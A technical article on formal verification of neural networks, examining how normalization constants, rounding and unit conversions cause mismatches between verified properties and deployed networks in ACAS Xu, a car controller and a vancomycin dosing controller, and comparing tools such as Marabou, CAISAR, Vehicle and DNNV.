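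The tutorial also uses 3.141592 for π, which is 0.00000065 too small. This causes almost no error because the same value appears in the bounds and in the divisor. The full circle normalizes to exactly −0.5 to 0.5, and the threshold of 3.10 moves by less than a millionth of a radian. If an author instead divides 3.141592 by an accurate 2π, the result is 0.4999999, and the query leaves out a sliver at each end of the angle range. At the maximum distance of 60,760 feet, each sliver is about half an inch wide.

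Rounding a bound can exclude an important value. In Jia and Rinard's statement of property 9, the heading interval starts at −3.141592. An intruder on exactly the opposite course has a heading of −π, which is slightly lower, so the property as written excludes it. In a quantized system, this could make the property vacuous, because the only grid heading near the interval is −π itself and a program that strictly applied the written bounds would find no grid points to check. Jia and Rinard's count of 60 implies that their program did include −π. MathWorks avoids the problem in properties 5 and 6 by starting the interval at −π.

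### When small differences change a verdict

For most inputs, a shift of a few thousandths of a foot has no visible effect. If a raw output changes by at most 1 per unit of network input, one 32-bit step in the distance changes the score by at most about 0.00002 points. This can reverse a verdict only if the score is almost exactly at its limit or two advisories are almost tied.

Equality constraints are more sensitive to rounding because a rounded value may not satisfy them. Property 4 requires ψ = 0, which is safe because the normalization mean is zero and 32-bit arithmetic represents zero exactly. But a requirement that the ownship fly at exactly 1,000 feet per second becomes X_3 = 0.318181… after normalization. The digits repeat forever, so neither a decimal in a query file nor a 32-bit number can equal this value. If the file contains 0.3181818182, a verifier may correctly find a violation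 in real arithmetic even though no 32-bit input meets the constraint. The property should instead use a narrow interval that contains at least one 32-bit number.

Many tools and competitions allow a small tolerance for such cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports one set of results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware. For ACAS Xu, this tolerance is 0.06 feet of distance. It also turns property 4's single heading into a very narrow interval.

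Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem. One verifier can prove the original property while another finds a counterexample just outside the property's input region, and both answers would be valid under the rules. The 2026 competition therefore requires inputs to meet the constraints exactly. Outputs may still miss their constraints by up to 10⁻⁴, which for ACAS Xu is 0.04 points of score. A tool gets full points for such a counterexample, but the organizers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. The heading in the Vehicle tutorial would have been close enough to count under the 2025 tolerance, but not under the 2026 rule.

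### Rounding inside the network

The network also rounds at every layer, and the result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier's correct result for a network in real arithmetic can be wrong for the same network in use. They built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or the order of additions, and every verifier they tested missed at least some of the changes in behavior. This is a serious concern if the supplier of a network might be malicious.

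The effect seems to be much smaller for ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a formally verified tool that assumes real arithmetic. Murray found some for 32-bit networks, but only at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, Murray searched only 8-bit images and found none for normally trained networks, but found some after altering the weights to amplify rounding errors. Murray's method adds a proven bound on the rounding error to the robustness check.

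Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, since the ONNX format leaves many details of the arithmetic unspecified. The tools for this are still weak. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 examples. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples and incorrect verdicts on 3%.

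### Rounding errors and wrong constants

Wrong constants can do far more damage than rounding. The table shows how far different errors can move a distance threshold near 56,000 feet:

| Cause | Shift in the threshold |
|---|---|
| Rounding the network input to 32 bits | up to 0.0018 ft |
| Rounding the bound to six decimals | up to 0.03 ft |
| CAISAR's shortened mean of 19,791.0 | 0.091 ft |
| Rounding the bound to three decimals | up to 30 ft |
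| Using a range of 60,760 instead of 60,261 | 297 ft |
| Taking both the mean and the range from the permitted values | 10,799 ft |

The last two rows show mistakes someone could make by reconstructing the constants from the minimum and maximum distance. CAISAR's shortened mean is off by about 25 steps between adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers, which is large for a rounding error but tiny for a wrong constant.

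The Vehicle counterexample contains both kinds of error. Its heading misses the bound by less than one part in a million, and its ownship speed is nearly 3% too low if the network is the standard one.

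## Building the normalization into the verified network

Most of the errors described so far arise when somebody restates a property in the network's own units. Nobody has to do this if the verifier receives the normalization map and the network as a single object. The combined network takes inputs in feet, radians and feet per second, so a query for property 1 can use X_0 ≥ 55,947.691 directly, and an engineer can read a counterexample without converting it.

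Somebody still has to enter the normalization constants when building the combined network, but only once per network. Translating the bounds by hand requires applying the constants again for every bound in every property.

### Folding the constants into the weights

The combined network doesn't need any extra layers if normalization is a subtraction and a division. Suppose the first layer computes Wz + b from the network input z, where W is the weight matrix and b the bias vector, and then applies its ReLUs. Substituting z = (x − m) / r gives

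W((x − m) / r) + b = (W / r)x + (b − W(m / r))

Here W / r is W with each column divided by the range of the corresponding input. The right-hand side is again a matrix times a vector plus a bias, so the normalization can be built into the layer, a step called folding. The new layer has weights W / r and bias b − W(m / r), and it gives the same outputs for physical inputs as the original layer gives for their normalized values.

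The output rescaling folds into the last layer in the same way. If that layer computes Vh + c from the values h of the last hidden layer, then

score = r_out(Vh + c) + m_out = (r_out·V)h + (r_out·c + m_out)

The layers in between don't change. In exact arithmetic, every ReLU receives the same value as before, so folding doesn't make the network itself more complicated.

As an example, take a unit in the first layer that receives only the two ACAS Xu speeds, with invented weights of 2.2 for the ownship's speed and −1.2 for the intruder's, and a bias of 0.5. The speeds have means of 650 and 600 and ranges of 1,100 and 1,200:

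| | Original unit | Folded unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for the ownship's speed | 2.2 | 2.2 / 1,100 = 0.002 |
| Weight for the intruder's speed | −1.2 | −1.2 / 1,200 = −0.001 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0.5 − (0.002 × 650 − 0.001 × 600) = −0.2 |
| Input for speeds of 1,200 and 960 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1,200 and 960 |
| Result before the ReLU | 1.1 − 0.36 + 0.5 = 1.24 | 2.4 − 0.96 − 0.2 = 1.24 |

If this unit feeds an output with weight 2 and bias −1, the raw output is 1.48, and denormalizing it with the ACAS Xu constants gives a score of about 560.96. The folded output has a weight of 747.9 and a bias of about −366.43, and it returns the same score directly.

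Someone who divides the weights but forgets to change the first bias gets 1.94 instead of 1.24, as if both means were zero. Feeding the unit the two means reveals the mistake, because the output should be the original bias of 0.5. This test can't detect a wrong range, however, because the range cancels out at the mean.

### Where folding needs care

Folding requires a first layer that is linear apart from its bias, with nothing in between. Clipping breaks this condition, but a ReLU network can still represent it exactly:

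min(max(x, lo), hi) = lo + ReLU(x − lo) − ReLU(x − hi)

Clipping all five ACAS Xu inputs takes one extra layer with ten ReLUs, compared with 300 in the network itself. A verifier would then treat out-of-range inputs as the standard evaluator does. If the property's input region stays within the permitted ranges, each new ReLU has the same state throughout the region and adds little work. ReLUs can't represent a logarithm exactly, so tools that only accept ReLU networks would need an approximation or a translated property.

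Folding normalization into the first layer of an image classifier can change the results near the image's edges. That layer is usually a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, and many networks pad the image with zeros so that the weights also fit at the edges. Zero represents the mean colour in a normalized image but black in the raw pixel values that the folded network takes. To avoid the mismatch, the builder can pad the image with the mean colour or keep the normalization as a separate layer.

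Folding can also increase rounding error. Suppose an input is air pressure, with a mean of 100,000 pascals and a range of 100. Normalization subtracts the mean from the input before multiplying by the weight, and subtracting these two large numbers is harmless in 32-bit arithmetic. The folded unit multiplies first and then subtracts two products, each about 1,000 times the weight, so its rounding error can be roughly 1,000 times larger. This hardly matters for ACAS Xu, because no input's mean is larger than its range.

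Folding in the normalization causes more trouble in networks that store weights as 8-bit integers. If the distance and an angle start with weights of equal size, folding makes the distance weight about 9,600 times smaller than the angle weight. The distance weight would then round to zero if the whole layer used a single scale.

### MathWorks' conversion for α,β-CROWN

Folding also works in reverse, and MathWorks publishes code that does this for ACAS Xu. Its own copies of the networks take physical units. To check property 6 with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds the outputs and splits the region where the bounds are too loose, it converts a network and the input bounds to the rescaled form used in the competition. The formulas follow from substituting x = r·z + m:

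| Parameter | Folding (rescaled to physical) | MathWorks' code (physical to rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | W / r | W·r |
| First-layer bias | b − W(m / r) | b + W·m |
| Last-layer weights | r_out·V | V / r_out |
| Last-layer bias | r_out·c + m_out | (c − m_out) / r_out |

MathWorks converts the network because it uses α,β-CROWN options that other researchers tuned for the competition's version. Input scale can also matter to a tool that splits the input region. Each of property 6's two boxes spans 50,000 feet in distance but 2.44 radians in θ. A tool that always halved the widest input would need 15 halvings to make the distance interval narrower than the θ interval, but two in rescaled units.

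There is a small error in the output conversion. It comes from the sign flip that MathWorks applies to the scores when it first loads the networks. If s is the original score, the network passed to the conversion code returns −s. The code then subtracts the usual mean and divides by the usual range:

(−s − 7.519) / 373.95

A competition network with its sign flipped would instead return

−(s − 7.519) / 373.95 = (−s + 7.519) / 373.95

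Flipping the sign of the scores also flips the sign of their mean, so the code should add 7.519 rather than subtract it. The two results differ by 2 × 7.519 / 373.95, or about 0.04, which is 15.04 points of score.

Property 6 is unaffected because all five outputs shift by the same amount and the property only compares them. The result also agrees with MathWorks' earlier proof. Property 1 has a fixed threshold, so there the shift could matter. The competition's bound of 3.9911 becomes "at least −3.9911" after the sign flip. On the converted network this requires

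(−s − 7.519) / 373.95 ≥ −3.9911

which means s ≤ 1484.96 instead of s ≤ 1500. A score of 1,490 satisfies property 1, but the converted network returns −4.0046, and the verifier would report a counterexample. A proof would still be valid, since the mistaken bound is stricter than the real one.

The error would cancel if the author applied the same formula to −1500 as to the network's outputs. The bound would then be −4.0313, and a score of exactly 1500 would fall on it. The error causes problems only when someone combines the converted network with a threshold from another source.

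For property 1, the MathWorks example covering all ten properties keeps the physical units instead of using this conversion, and it builds the threshold into the network. An extra layer returns two numbers: 1500 minus the clear-of-conflict score, and a constant zero. The property holds if the first number never falls below the second. This lets a function that can only check whether the chosen class stays the same verify a numerical limit. But the 1500 has to be in the units of the layer before it. Adding the same layer to a converted network would allow scores of more than 560,000.

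### Options that are off by default

Several tools can automatically fold the normalization constants in ACAS Xu's original .nnet files into the network. According to the NNet repository, which documents the format, these files list the means and ranges in two lines before the weights. The weights are meant for rescaled inputs, so the developers of each program that reads the file have to decide what to do with those two lines.

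The Python interface of Marabou has an option called normalize for this purpose. When it is on, the reader adjusts the weights and biases to include both the input and the output normalization. It is off by default, and the documentation then requires properties with the normalization already worked in. (*Marabou Tutorial*, a set of teaching slides, calls this online documentation outdated, so users should check the default in their installed version.)

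ModelVerification.jl's *NNet Converter* describes a converter to the ONNX format with an option, normalizeNetwork, that folds the normalization constants into the network. This option is also off by default. The page lists no such option for its converter to TensorFlow's format. pycasx, a Python package with an adapted copy of the ONNX converter, keeps the option and also leaves it off by default.

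The default suits people who run the standard benchmark, because its published query files already contain rescaled bounds. A user who overlooks this default and writes bounds in feet gets the mismatch described earlier, where the query places the intruder thousands of miles away. Turning the option on and then loading a standard VNN-LIB file causes the opposite mismatch, where a rescaled bound of 0.6 is treated as 0.6 feet.

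ONNX users are more at risk of a normalization mismatch than .nnet users. By default, the converter writes the original weights to the ONNX file but doesn't copy the normalization constants from the .nnet header. The documented command for converting back to .nnet takes only the two file names, so users can't supply the missing means and ranges through it.

Marabou's function for evaluating a .nnet network has separate options for normalizing the inputs and converting the outputs back to their original scale. A user who replays a counterexample to property 1 with only the input option enabled will see a raw output, such as 5, and may conclude that it is far below the property's limit of 1,500. On the original scale, that output is a score of about 1,877, which violates the property.

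### Normalization in a CAISAR specification

CAISAR lets the author write the normalization as part of the specification and changes the network automatically. *Contextualized warning in ACAS-Xu* (Girard, 2023) added a note to the CAISAR manual about built-in normalization functions promised for a future release. The later CAISAR specification for ACAS Xu defines these functions itself, in WhyML, the language of the program verification platform Why3. In the central part of property 1, the first line normalizes the physical input, the second applies the network and selects the clear-of-conflict output, and the third converts that output back into a score. Separate lines require the physical input to meet the property's conditions, stated in feet and feet per second, and the score to be at most 1500. A reader can therefore see the requirement, the normalization and the network in the order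 the running system uses them.

The language's type checker would accept a specification that normalizes an input twice, because physical inputs and network inputs have the same type in this file.

CAISAR converts the network into a graph of operations and searches the specification for arithmetic that VNN-LIB can't express. It moves that arithmetic from the formula into new graph nodes. For ACAS Xu, the new nodes pick out each of the five inputs, subtract its mean and divide by its range. A Concat node then joins the five results into a vector for the original first layer. For property 1, further nodes after the last layer undo the score's normalization. CAISAR writes the result as a new ONNX file, with a query in physical units, so that an ordinary verifier can read them.

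This approach is more general than folding. Alberti and colleagues also use it to pass one network's output to another, or to compare two networks on the same input, neither of which fits into a standard VNN-LIB 1.0 query. However, it makes the graph more complicated, and the new nodes handle one number at a time, whereas verifiers are usually optimized for operations on large arrays.

### CAISAR's test on all ten properties

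CAISAR's specification also includes a second form of each property, which leaves the network unchanged and gives the verifier conditions on the rescaled inputs. Both forms should have the same answer, so Alberti and colleagues could test the graph editing by running both. They checked each property on one network and averaged the times over three runs. In this table, times are in seconds, "original" means the unchanged network, and "combined" means the network with normalization built in.

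| Property | PyRAT, original | PyRAT, combined | nnenum, original | nnenum, combined | Marabou in Python, original | Marabou in Python, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved, 8 | proved, 11 | proved, 4 | proved, 4 | proved, 5 | timeout, 243 |
| 2 | proved, 19 | proved, 38 | proved, 4 | crash, 6 | proved, 26 | timeout, 243 |
| 3 | timeout, 246 | timeout, 246 | proved, 4 | proved, 4 | timeout, 243 | timeout, 243 |
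| 4 | proved, 25 | timeout, 246 | proved, 4 | proved, 4 | proved, 36 | violated, 4 |
| 5 | timeout, 246 | timeout, 246 | proved, 4 | proved, 5 | proved, 93 | violated, 5 |
| 6 | proved, 156 | timeout, 426 | proved, 7 | crash, 13 | proved, 566 | timeout, 1,925 |
| 7 | timeout, 246 | timeout, 246 | violated, 119 | crash, 4 | timeout, 484 | timeout, 484 |
| 8 | timeout, 246 | timeout, 246 | violated, 4 | violated, 4 | violated, 8 | timeout, 248 |
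| 9 | proved, 61 | timeout, 246 | proved, 6 | proved, 9 | proved, 222 | violated, 5 |
| 10 | proved, 13 | timeout, 246 | proved, 4 | proved, 5 | violated, 151 | violated, 245 |

PyRAT proved six properties on the original networks but only two on the combined ones, though none of its new answers contradicted the earlier ones. nnenum gave the same answers as before for seven properties, taking at most three seconds longer, and crashed on the other three because of a known bug in the code that reads ONNX files. As expected, the standard version of Marabou failed on all ten combined networks because it doesn't support Concat.

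Marabou's Python version supports more operations, but it returned counterexamples for properties 4, 5 and 9, which it had proved on the original networks. These wrong answers took about five seconds each, while the proofs had taken between 36 and 222 seconds. It also reported a violation of property 10 on the original network, which standard Marabou had proved in 83 seconds. Alberti and colleagues suspect floating-point problems in that case, since Marabou printed warnings about its arithmetic and CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers for networks that use 32-bit ones. They also found inconsistencies between the two versions of Marabou and reported them to its developers. Marabou's public issue list already included a discrepancy between its C++ and Python network parsers in February 2024, for a different network.

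CAISAR's *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), which accompanied an earlier submission of the paper, applies small patches to the verifiers Marabou and nnenum. The nnenum patch lets an input appear several times in the graph, which the combined network needs because it picks out five values from the same vector. The Marabou patch removes a rule that all inputs must have the same shape. CAISAR's developers say the patches affect only the code that reads the network, but both tools had trouble with that code.

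None of the combined networks passed a property that the same tool had found violated on the original. All the wrong answers were false alarms, which users can detect by running the counterexample through the original network. That is somewhat reassuring, though ten properties and three working tools are a small sample.

It's hard to tell how much of the slowdown comes from the extra nodes. The combined queries also use physical units, which may suit a tool's splitting strategy less well, and the artifact's instructions give PyRAT a different configuration for each form. Folding the normalization into the network's first layer would help to separate these causes, but the experiment doesn't include such a version. Folding is possible because the operations CAISAR puts in front of an ACAS Xu network amount to a subtraction and a division. The folded network would have no Concat node, and standard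 Marabou could probably read it.

### Verifying one network and deploying another

If CAISAR proves a property of its combined network while the aircraft runs separate normalization code followed by the original network, the verified file is not the deployed one, and somebody still has to show that the two versions compute the same thing. A wrong constant in the combined network also shifts the region being checked, just as it would in a hand translation. CAISAR's shortened distance mean moves property 1's threshold by 0.091 feet in both of its forms. Even with the right constants, the combined network and the deployed version can round differently.

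The usual reply is to deploy the combined network. This is technically easy for ACAS Xu, and MathWorks' copies already take physical inputs and return scores. MATLAB also makes it possible without editing weights. MathWorks documents a layer that undoes the normalization of a network's training targets, so the exported network can return physical quantities. The verifier and the running system can then use the same file.

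Building the normalization into the network changes the effect of a wrong constant. Suppose the builder divides the ownship's speed by 1,200 instead of 1,100 and the aircraft runs the resulting network. Its advice will probably be worse, because the weights expect a different scale. But a proof of property 3 now covers speeds from 980 to 1,200 feet per second in the network the aircraft runs, and a counterexample is a real fault in that network. Because the error is now in the network instead of the proof, ordinary testing and the verifier both have a chance of finding it.

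Developers who deploy the combined network have to remove the old normalization code, or the aircraft will normalize every input twice. They also have to repeat any tests that depended on the exact numerical behaviour of the original network, and a team that stores weights as 8-bit integers may need to keep normalization as a separate layer. Unit conversion and angle wrapping usually remain outside the network file, so if a sensor starts reporting metres, a network that takes feet will process the numbers without raising an error.

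## Specification languages that use physical units

Another remedy is to convert the property in software and leave the network unchanged. The user writes the property in feet and radians and states the normalization map once, and the software computes the normalized values for the verifier. The verified network file is then the one the aircraft runs, so nobody has to retest a new file.

### Normalized bounds computed in Python

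DNNV's Python file for property 3 is a small step toward specifying properties in physical units. It contains the physical bounds and the normalization constants, and normalizes the bounds in code.

The property itself is still about network inputs:

```
Forall(
    x, Implies(x_min_normalized <= x <= x_max_normalized,
               argmin(N(x)) != 0),
)
```

Here x is the vector that the network receives, so Python has converted only the bounds. If the property also required the ownship to be at least as fast as the intruder, the author would still have to derive 22·X_3 − 24·X_4 ≥ −1 by hand. A limit on a score would also need a separate conversion.

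The code also relies on every range being positive. A negative range would swap the lower and upper bounds and make the property vacuous, because Python does not treat the two arrays as the ends of an interval.

### From a car's safety to its controller

In Vehicle, the user states the property over physical inputs and declares the normalization as a function, and the compiler derives the condition on the network. Daggitt and colleagues distinguish a system property, which concerns the whole car or aircraft, from a solution property, which is stated in physical units and concerns the network together with its rescaling. The network property is the corresponding condition on the raw inputs and outputs of the network itself. Their example of a car in a crosswind shows where the numbers in a solution property come from.

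The system property is that the car never leaves a road 6 metres wide, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. Let p and q be the car's current and previous distances from the centre line, and let y be the change in velocity that the network chooses. Velocity and wind together have just moved the car by p − q, so in the model

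next position = p + (p − q) + y + change in wind

The network receives the sensor readings x and x′ rather than p and q, and replacing 2p − q with 2x − x′ introduces an error of at most 0.75. If y + 2x − x′ lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25, the next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the car is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the same argument works at every later step.

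The solution property is the limit of 1.25 for readings of up to 3.25 metres. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, that this limit keeps the car on the road. Their proof involves no neural network or normalized numbers, so a road engineer could check it.

The normalization appears only in the Vehicle specification. In shortened form:

```
@network
controller : Input -> Output

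normalise : Input -> Input
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The expression `x ! i` means component `i` of `x`. The definition of `safeInput` contains the value 3.25 metres, and `safeOutput` applies the controller to `normalise x` and compares the result with 1.25. The compiler uses these definitions to derive the network property with the coefficients 16 and −8, which the author never needs to see.

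### How the compiler removes the physical variables

VNN-LIB queries can only mention the network's own inputs and outputs, so the compiler must eliminate every physical variable. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* describes how it does this:

1. It negates the property, because a verifier searches for violations.
2. It replaces each use of the network with new variables for the network's inputs and outputs, and records an equation between those inputs and whatever expression the author passed to the network.
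3. It solves the equations for the physical variables and substitutes the solutions into all the other conditions.
4. It writes the remaining conditions as one or more queries.

The paper's first example asks whether a network can return a positive number when it receives the sum and the difference of two positive quantities, a0 and a1. Step 2 gives the equations

x0 = a0 + a1
x1 = a0 − a1

Adding them gives a0 = 0.5(x0 + x1), and subtracting them gives a1 = 0.5(x0 − x1). After the substitution, the query contains only network variables:

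```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input x real [2])
  (declare-output y real []))

(assert (and
  (> (* 0.5 (+ x[0] x[1])) 0.0)
  (> (* 0.5 (- x[0] x[1])) 0.0)
  (> y 0.0)))
```

The two original conditions described a quarter of the plane. In network inputs, they describe a wedge between the lines x1 = x0 and x1 = −x0, so converting the bounds one at a time would produce the wrong region.

The ACAS Xu map is simpler because each network input depends on one physical quantity. For the distance, the compiler finds ρ = 60,261·X_0 + 19,791.091. Substituting this into property 3's condition ρ ≥ 1,500 gives the familiar X_0 ≥ −0.30353. Unlike DNNV's example, this approach needs no extra work from the author when a range is negative or a condition compares the two speeds.

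The declared map can also include unit conversions. For a distance d in metres, the map becomes X_0 = (d / 0.3048 − 19,791.091) / 60,261, or equivalently d = 18,367.55·X_0 + 6,032.32. A lower bound of 457.2 metres then gives the same −0.30353. Writing "metres" in a comment, as in the Vehicle tutorial, does not convert the value.

### Compile times and rejected specifications

Solving equations one number at a time would be too slow for images. With Gaussian elimination, the standard method, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of variables, reaching about 480 million for a small 784-pixel image. Vehicle first tries to solve for the whole image at once, and splits it into rows and then single pixels only if that fails.

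This seems to work well for common properties. For robustness and monotonicity (a property that compares two runs of the same network), compile time grew linearly as the number of inputs rose from 100 to 6,000. When the developers forced the compiler to handle each element separately, robustness properties became impractical even for fairly small networks. In the worst case, running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the input array, though few published specifications come close to this.

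All ten ACAS Xu properties took 0.47 seconds on a laptop processor and produced 42 queries. The paper gives only the total, but counting the ways to violate each property gives the same number. Properties 1 to 4 need one query each. Properties 5, 9 and 10 need four each, one for every output that might beat the required advisory, and property 6 needs eight because it also has two angle ranges. Property 7 needs two. Property 8 needs sixteen, because clear-of-conflict and weak left can each fail to be lowest in four ways. Someone writing the queries by hand could cover property 8 with three, because a violation means that one of the other three outputs is below both. If this count is right, the compiler's queries require some extra verification work, but the user doesn't have to spot that simplification.

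Vehicle rejects two kinds of specification. The first nests "for all" and "there exists" one inside the other, as in "for every distance and angle, there is an intruder speed at which the network advises a turn". A VNN-LIB query can only test whether some input meets a list of conditions, so no query can express such a specification.

It also rejects normalization maps that its equation solver can't invert. With a solver for linear equations the map must be linear, and a logarithm would need a more powerful solver. Clipping is a harder case. For distances above 60,760 feet, the clipped network input is always 0.6799, so no equation contains the distance and the published algorithm stops with an error. (Daggitt and colleagues also mention Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which can remove a variable from inequalities alone, so the actual program may accept some of these cases.)

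The evidence that the Vehicle compiler is correct is incomplete. Daggitt and colleagues report machine-checked proofs in Agda that it generates sound verifier queries. The paper on the algorithm gives an informal argument for soundness and leaves a fully formal proof to future work, so the Agda proofs probably cover a simplified model of the compiler rather than the version people run.

### A controller for antibiotic doses

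Typing the constants into a specification can introduce mistakes, such as the tutorial's range of 1,200 for the ownship's speed. Vehicle can instead load the constants from a file. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification declares the five means and five standard deviations as datasets, and the compiler reads them from files made from the data.

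The researchers wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. In their model, each dose raises the concentration to a peak, after which its contribution declines. If the next dose never comes before the previous one has peaked, all earlier contributions are already declining when the network makes its decision. It is therefore enough that

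current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit

The peak is proportional to the dose, so this condition is linear in the network's output and Marabou can check it. Marabou cannot handle the exponential functions or the unlimited sequence of doses, so the researchers handled them in Rocq, another interactive theorem prover.

They had to adjust the condition because Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities. Up to 99% of the limit, the revised property requires the total to stay strictly below the limit. In the last 1%, it requires the dose to be small enough for the proof to treat it as zero. A Rocq proof shows that the two parts together are sufficient.

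The theorem relies on considerable assumptions, including that the body is one well-mixed volume and that each patient's absorption and elimination rates are known. It also depends on Marabou's answer, which Rocq accepts without a proof. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and the researchers didn't evaluate how well the network chose doses. The theorem applies to a real device only if the device normalizes its measurements with the same means and standard deviations.

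### Exporting verified properties to theorem provers

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended Vehicle, which could already export to Agda, to export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well. They proved in all four that the car stays on the road. Their larger example, the vancomycin controller, has a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines.

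None of the four provers examines the network. The exported file declares the network as a function with unknown contents and adds the verified property as an axiom or an assumption. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can use a stored hash to check that the network file hasn't changed since verification. The exports to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra have no such check, so the old safety proof would still pass if someone retrained the network.

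Vehicle stores hashes of datasets as well as networks. This is another reason to load normalization constants from a file, since changing the mean would then invalidate the stored result. But the hash only covers the copy of the constants that Vehicle reads, and the software on the device may use a different copy.

The vancomycin example also shows how much depends on declared values in general. The paper's sample command for the verifier sets the absorption rate to 3.5 and the elimination rate to 4.5, while the exported Rocq file has them reversed. For a patient at a concentration of 20, with a volume of 10 and a limit of 30, the file's values allow a safe dose of about 241 units, and the command's values allow about 310. The command and the file probably come from different runs, and the export should contain whatever values Vehicle stored during verification. Still, no tool in the chain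 can check which pair describes the patient.

### The declared map and the deployed map

According to Daggitt and colleagues, Vehicle aims to bridge the embedding gap. It automates a step that people would otherwise do informally, showing that the query matches the physical property. If the compiler is correct and the verifier finds no violation, the solution property holds for u ∘ f ∘ e, where f is the network, e the declared normalization and u the declared output rescaling. The running system computes u ∘ f ∘ e′, where e′ is the normalization that its programmers wrote. The theorem applies to the running system only if e and e′ agree on the inputs that the property covers.

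The car shows what happens if they don't. Suppose the specification normalizes readings with (x + 4) / 8, as published, but the car's software uses (x + 5) / 10. (This is an invented error.) The verifier has proved that

−1.25 < y + 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4 < 1.25

In the real car, x0 is (x + 5) / 10 and x1 is (x′ + 5) / 10, so the proved statement becomes

−1.25 < y + 1.6x − 0.8x′ < 1.25

The safety argument requires 2x − x′ in the middle. If both readings are 2.5 metres, the difference between the two expressions is 0.5, and y + 2x − x′ can be as high as 1.75. With the worst sensor errors and wind, the car could end up almost 3.5 metres from the centre, half a metre off the road. Every file would still pass its checks, because the specification, the queries and the Agda proof all use the same wrong map.

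Declaring the map once makes some errors less likely. An author can't forget to convert one of the bounds or convert it twice, and a reviewer has only one set of constants to check. But a wrong constant affects every property. It may also affect training, because Vehicle can turn a property into a loss function, a penalty that training tries to reduce. A network trained with a wrong map learns to satisfy the wrong property, so it is more likely to pass verification against that same property.

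### Two names for one type

A type checker could at least catch an author who confuses physical and network inputs if the two had different types. In the car's specification, normalise has the type Input -> Input, so both kinds of vector have the same type and the checker can't detect the mistake.

The vancomycin specification looks safer:

```
type UnnormalisedInputVector = Tensor Real [5]
type InputVector = Tensor Real [5]
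```

Its normalization function takes the first type and returns the second, but both names are abbreviations for five real numbers, so Vehicle treats them as interchangeable.

The specification labels the vector with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 as an InputVector, the name for normalized inputs. It then passes that vector to normpk, which normalizes its input before running the network and so expects an UnnormalisedInputVector. The calculation is still correct despite the wrong labels, because the input is normalized exactly once. Sirman and colleagues report no type error, and the Rocq file that Vehicle generated for the other paper contains the same mismatch, so the type checker must have accepted it. It would also accept a specification that normalized the input twice or not at all.

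That Rocq file does omit the normalization. It defines normpk x as pk x, the bare network, although the conditions are still in degrees and years. The reason isn't clear. The developers may have built the scaling into this network or trained it on unscaled inputs, in which case the file is correct. If the network takes standardized values instead, the file has the same types but describes patients whose temperature is 36.5 to 40 standard deviations above the mean.

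Giving unnormalised and normalised inputs incompatible types would catch these mistakes. The author would have to call normalise to convert one to the other, and calling it twice would be an error. The export to Isabelle/HOL comes close, since it creates a new type for each named vector. But it does this to record each vector's length, and it adds automatic conversions so that types with the same shape can be combined. Even a strict type system couldn't distinguish a range of 1,200 from one of 1,100.

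### What Vehicle's developers say about DNNV and CAISAR

The paper on Vehicle's compiler criticizes DNNV and CAISAR for requiring physical variables to be direct network inputs or allowing only limited transformations of them. It concludes that their specifications can't in general include normalization. It also says that both tools allow only one use of one network.

The first criticism applies to the DNNV example, where the property is about the normalized vector. Neither criticism applies to the current version of CAISAR, because its ACAS Xu specification includes the normalization and it can pass one network's output to another. The paper cites a 2022 description of CAISAR, so both criticisms may have been fair for that version.

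*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, whose authors include developers of both Vehicle and CAISAR, is more favorable to CAISAR but not always more accurate. It says CAISAR can handle several networks, which contradicts the compiler paper, but it lists Vehicle as the only existing tool that addresses the embedding gap. It also says DNNV's language lacks quantifiers, although DNNV's examples use Forall. This may refer to the compiler paper's milder criticism that specification writers can't use quantifiers wherever they like.

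For normalization, the tools differ mainly in what they convert:

| | DNNV's example | Vehicle | CAISAR's ACAS Xu file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the constants are | Python arrays | A function in the specification, or data files | A function in the specification |
| Variables in the property | Network inputs | Physical inputs | Physical inputs |
| Network that the verifier reads | Original | Original | New file with the normalization added |
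| Bounds in the query | Normalized | Normalized | Physical |
| Do types prevent double normalization? | No | No | No |

Vehicle's approach avoids the crashes and wrong answers that CAISAR's edited networks caused in some verifiers. CAISAR works with more verifiers, so its users can compare several tools on the same property.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

The new version of the VNN-LIB query format gives these compilers a better-defined target. Roy and colleagues specify its grammar, its type rules and the exact mathematical meaning of each query, and they have encoded the whole standard in Agda to check its consistency. A formal definition is difficult because the network is in a separate ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. They therefore list what any network format must provide, such as number types and a function for each network, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list, so a new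 release of ONNX doesn't require a new release of VNN-LIB.

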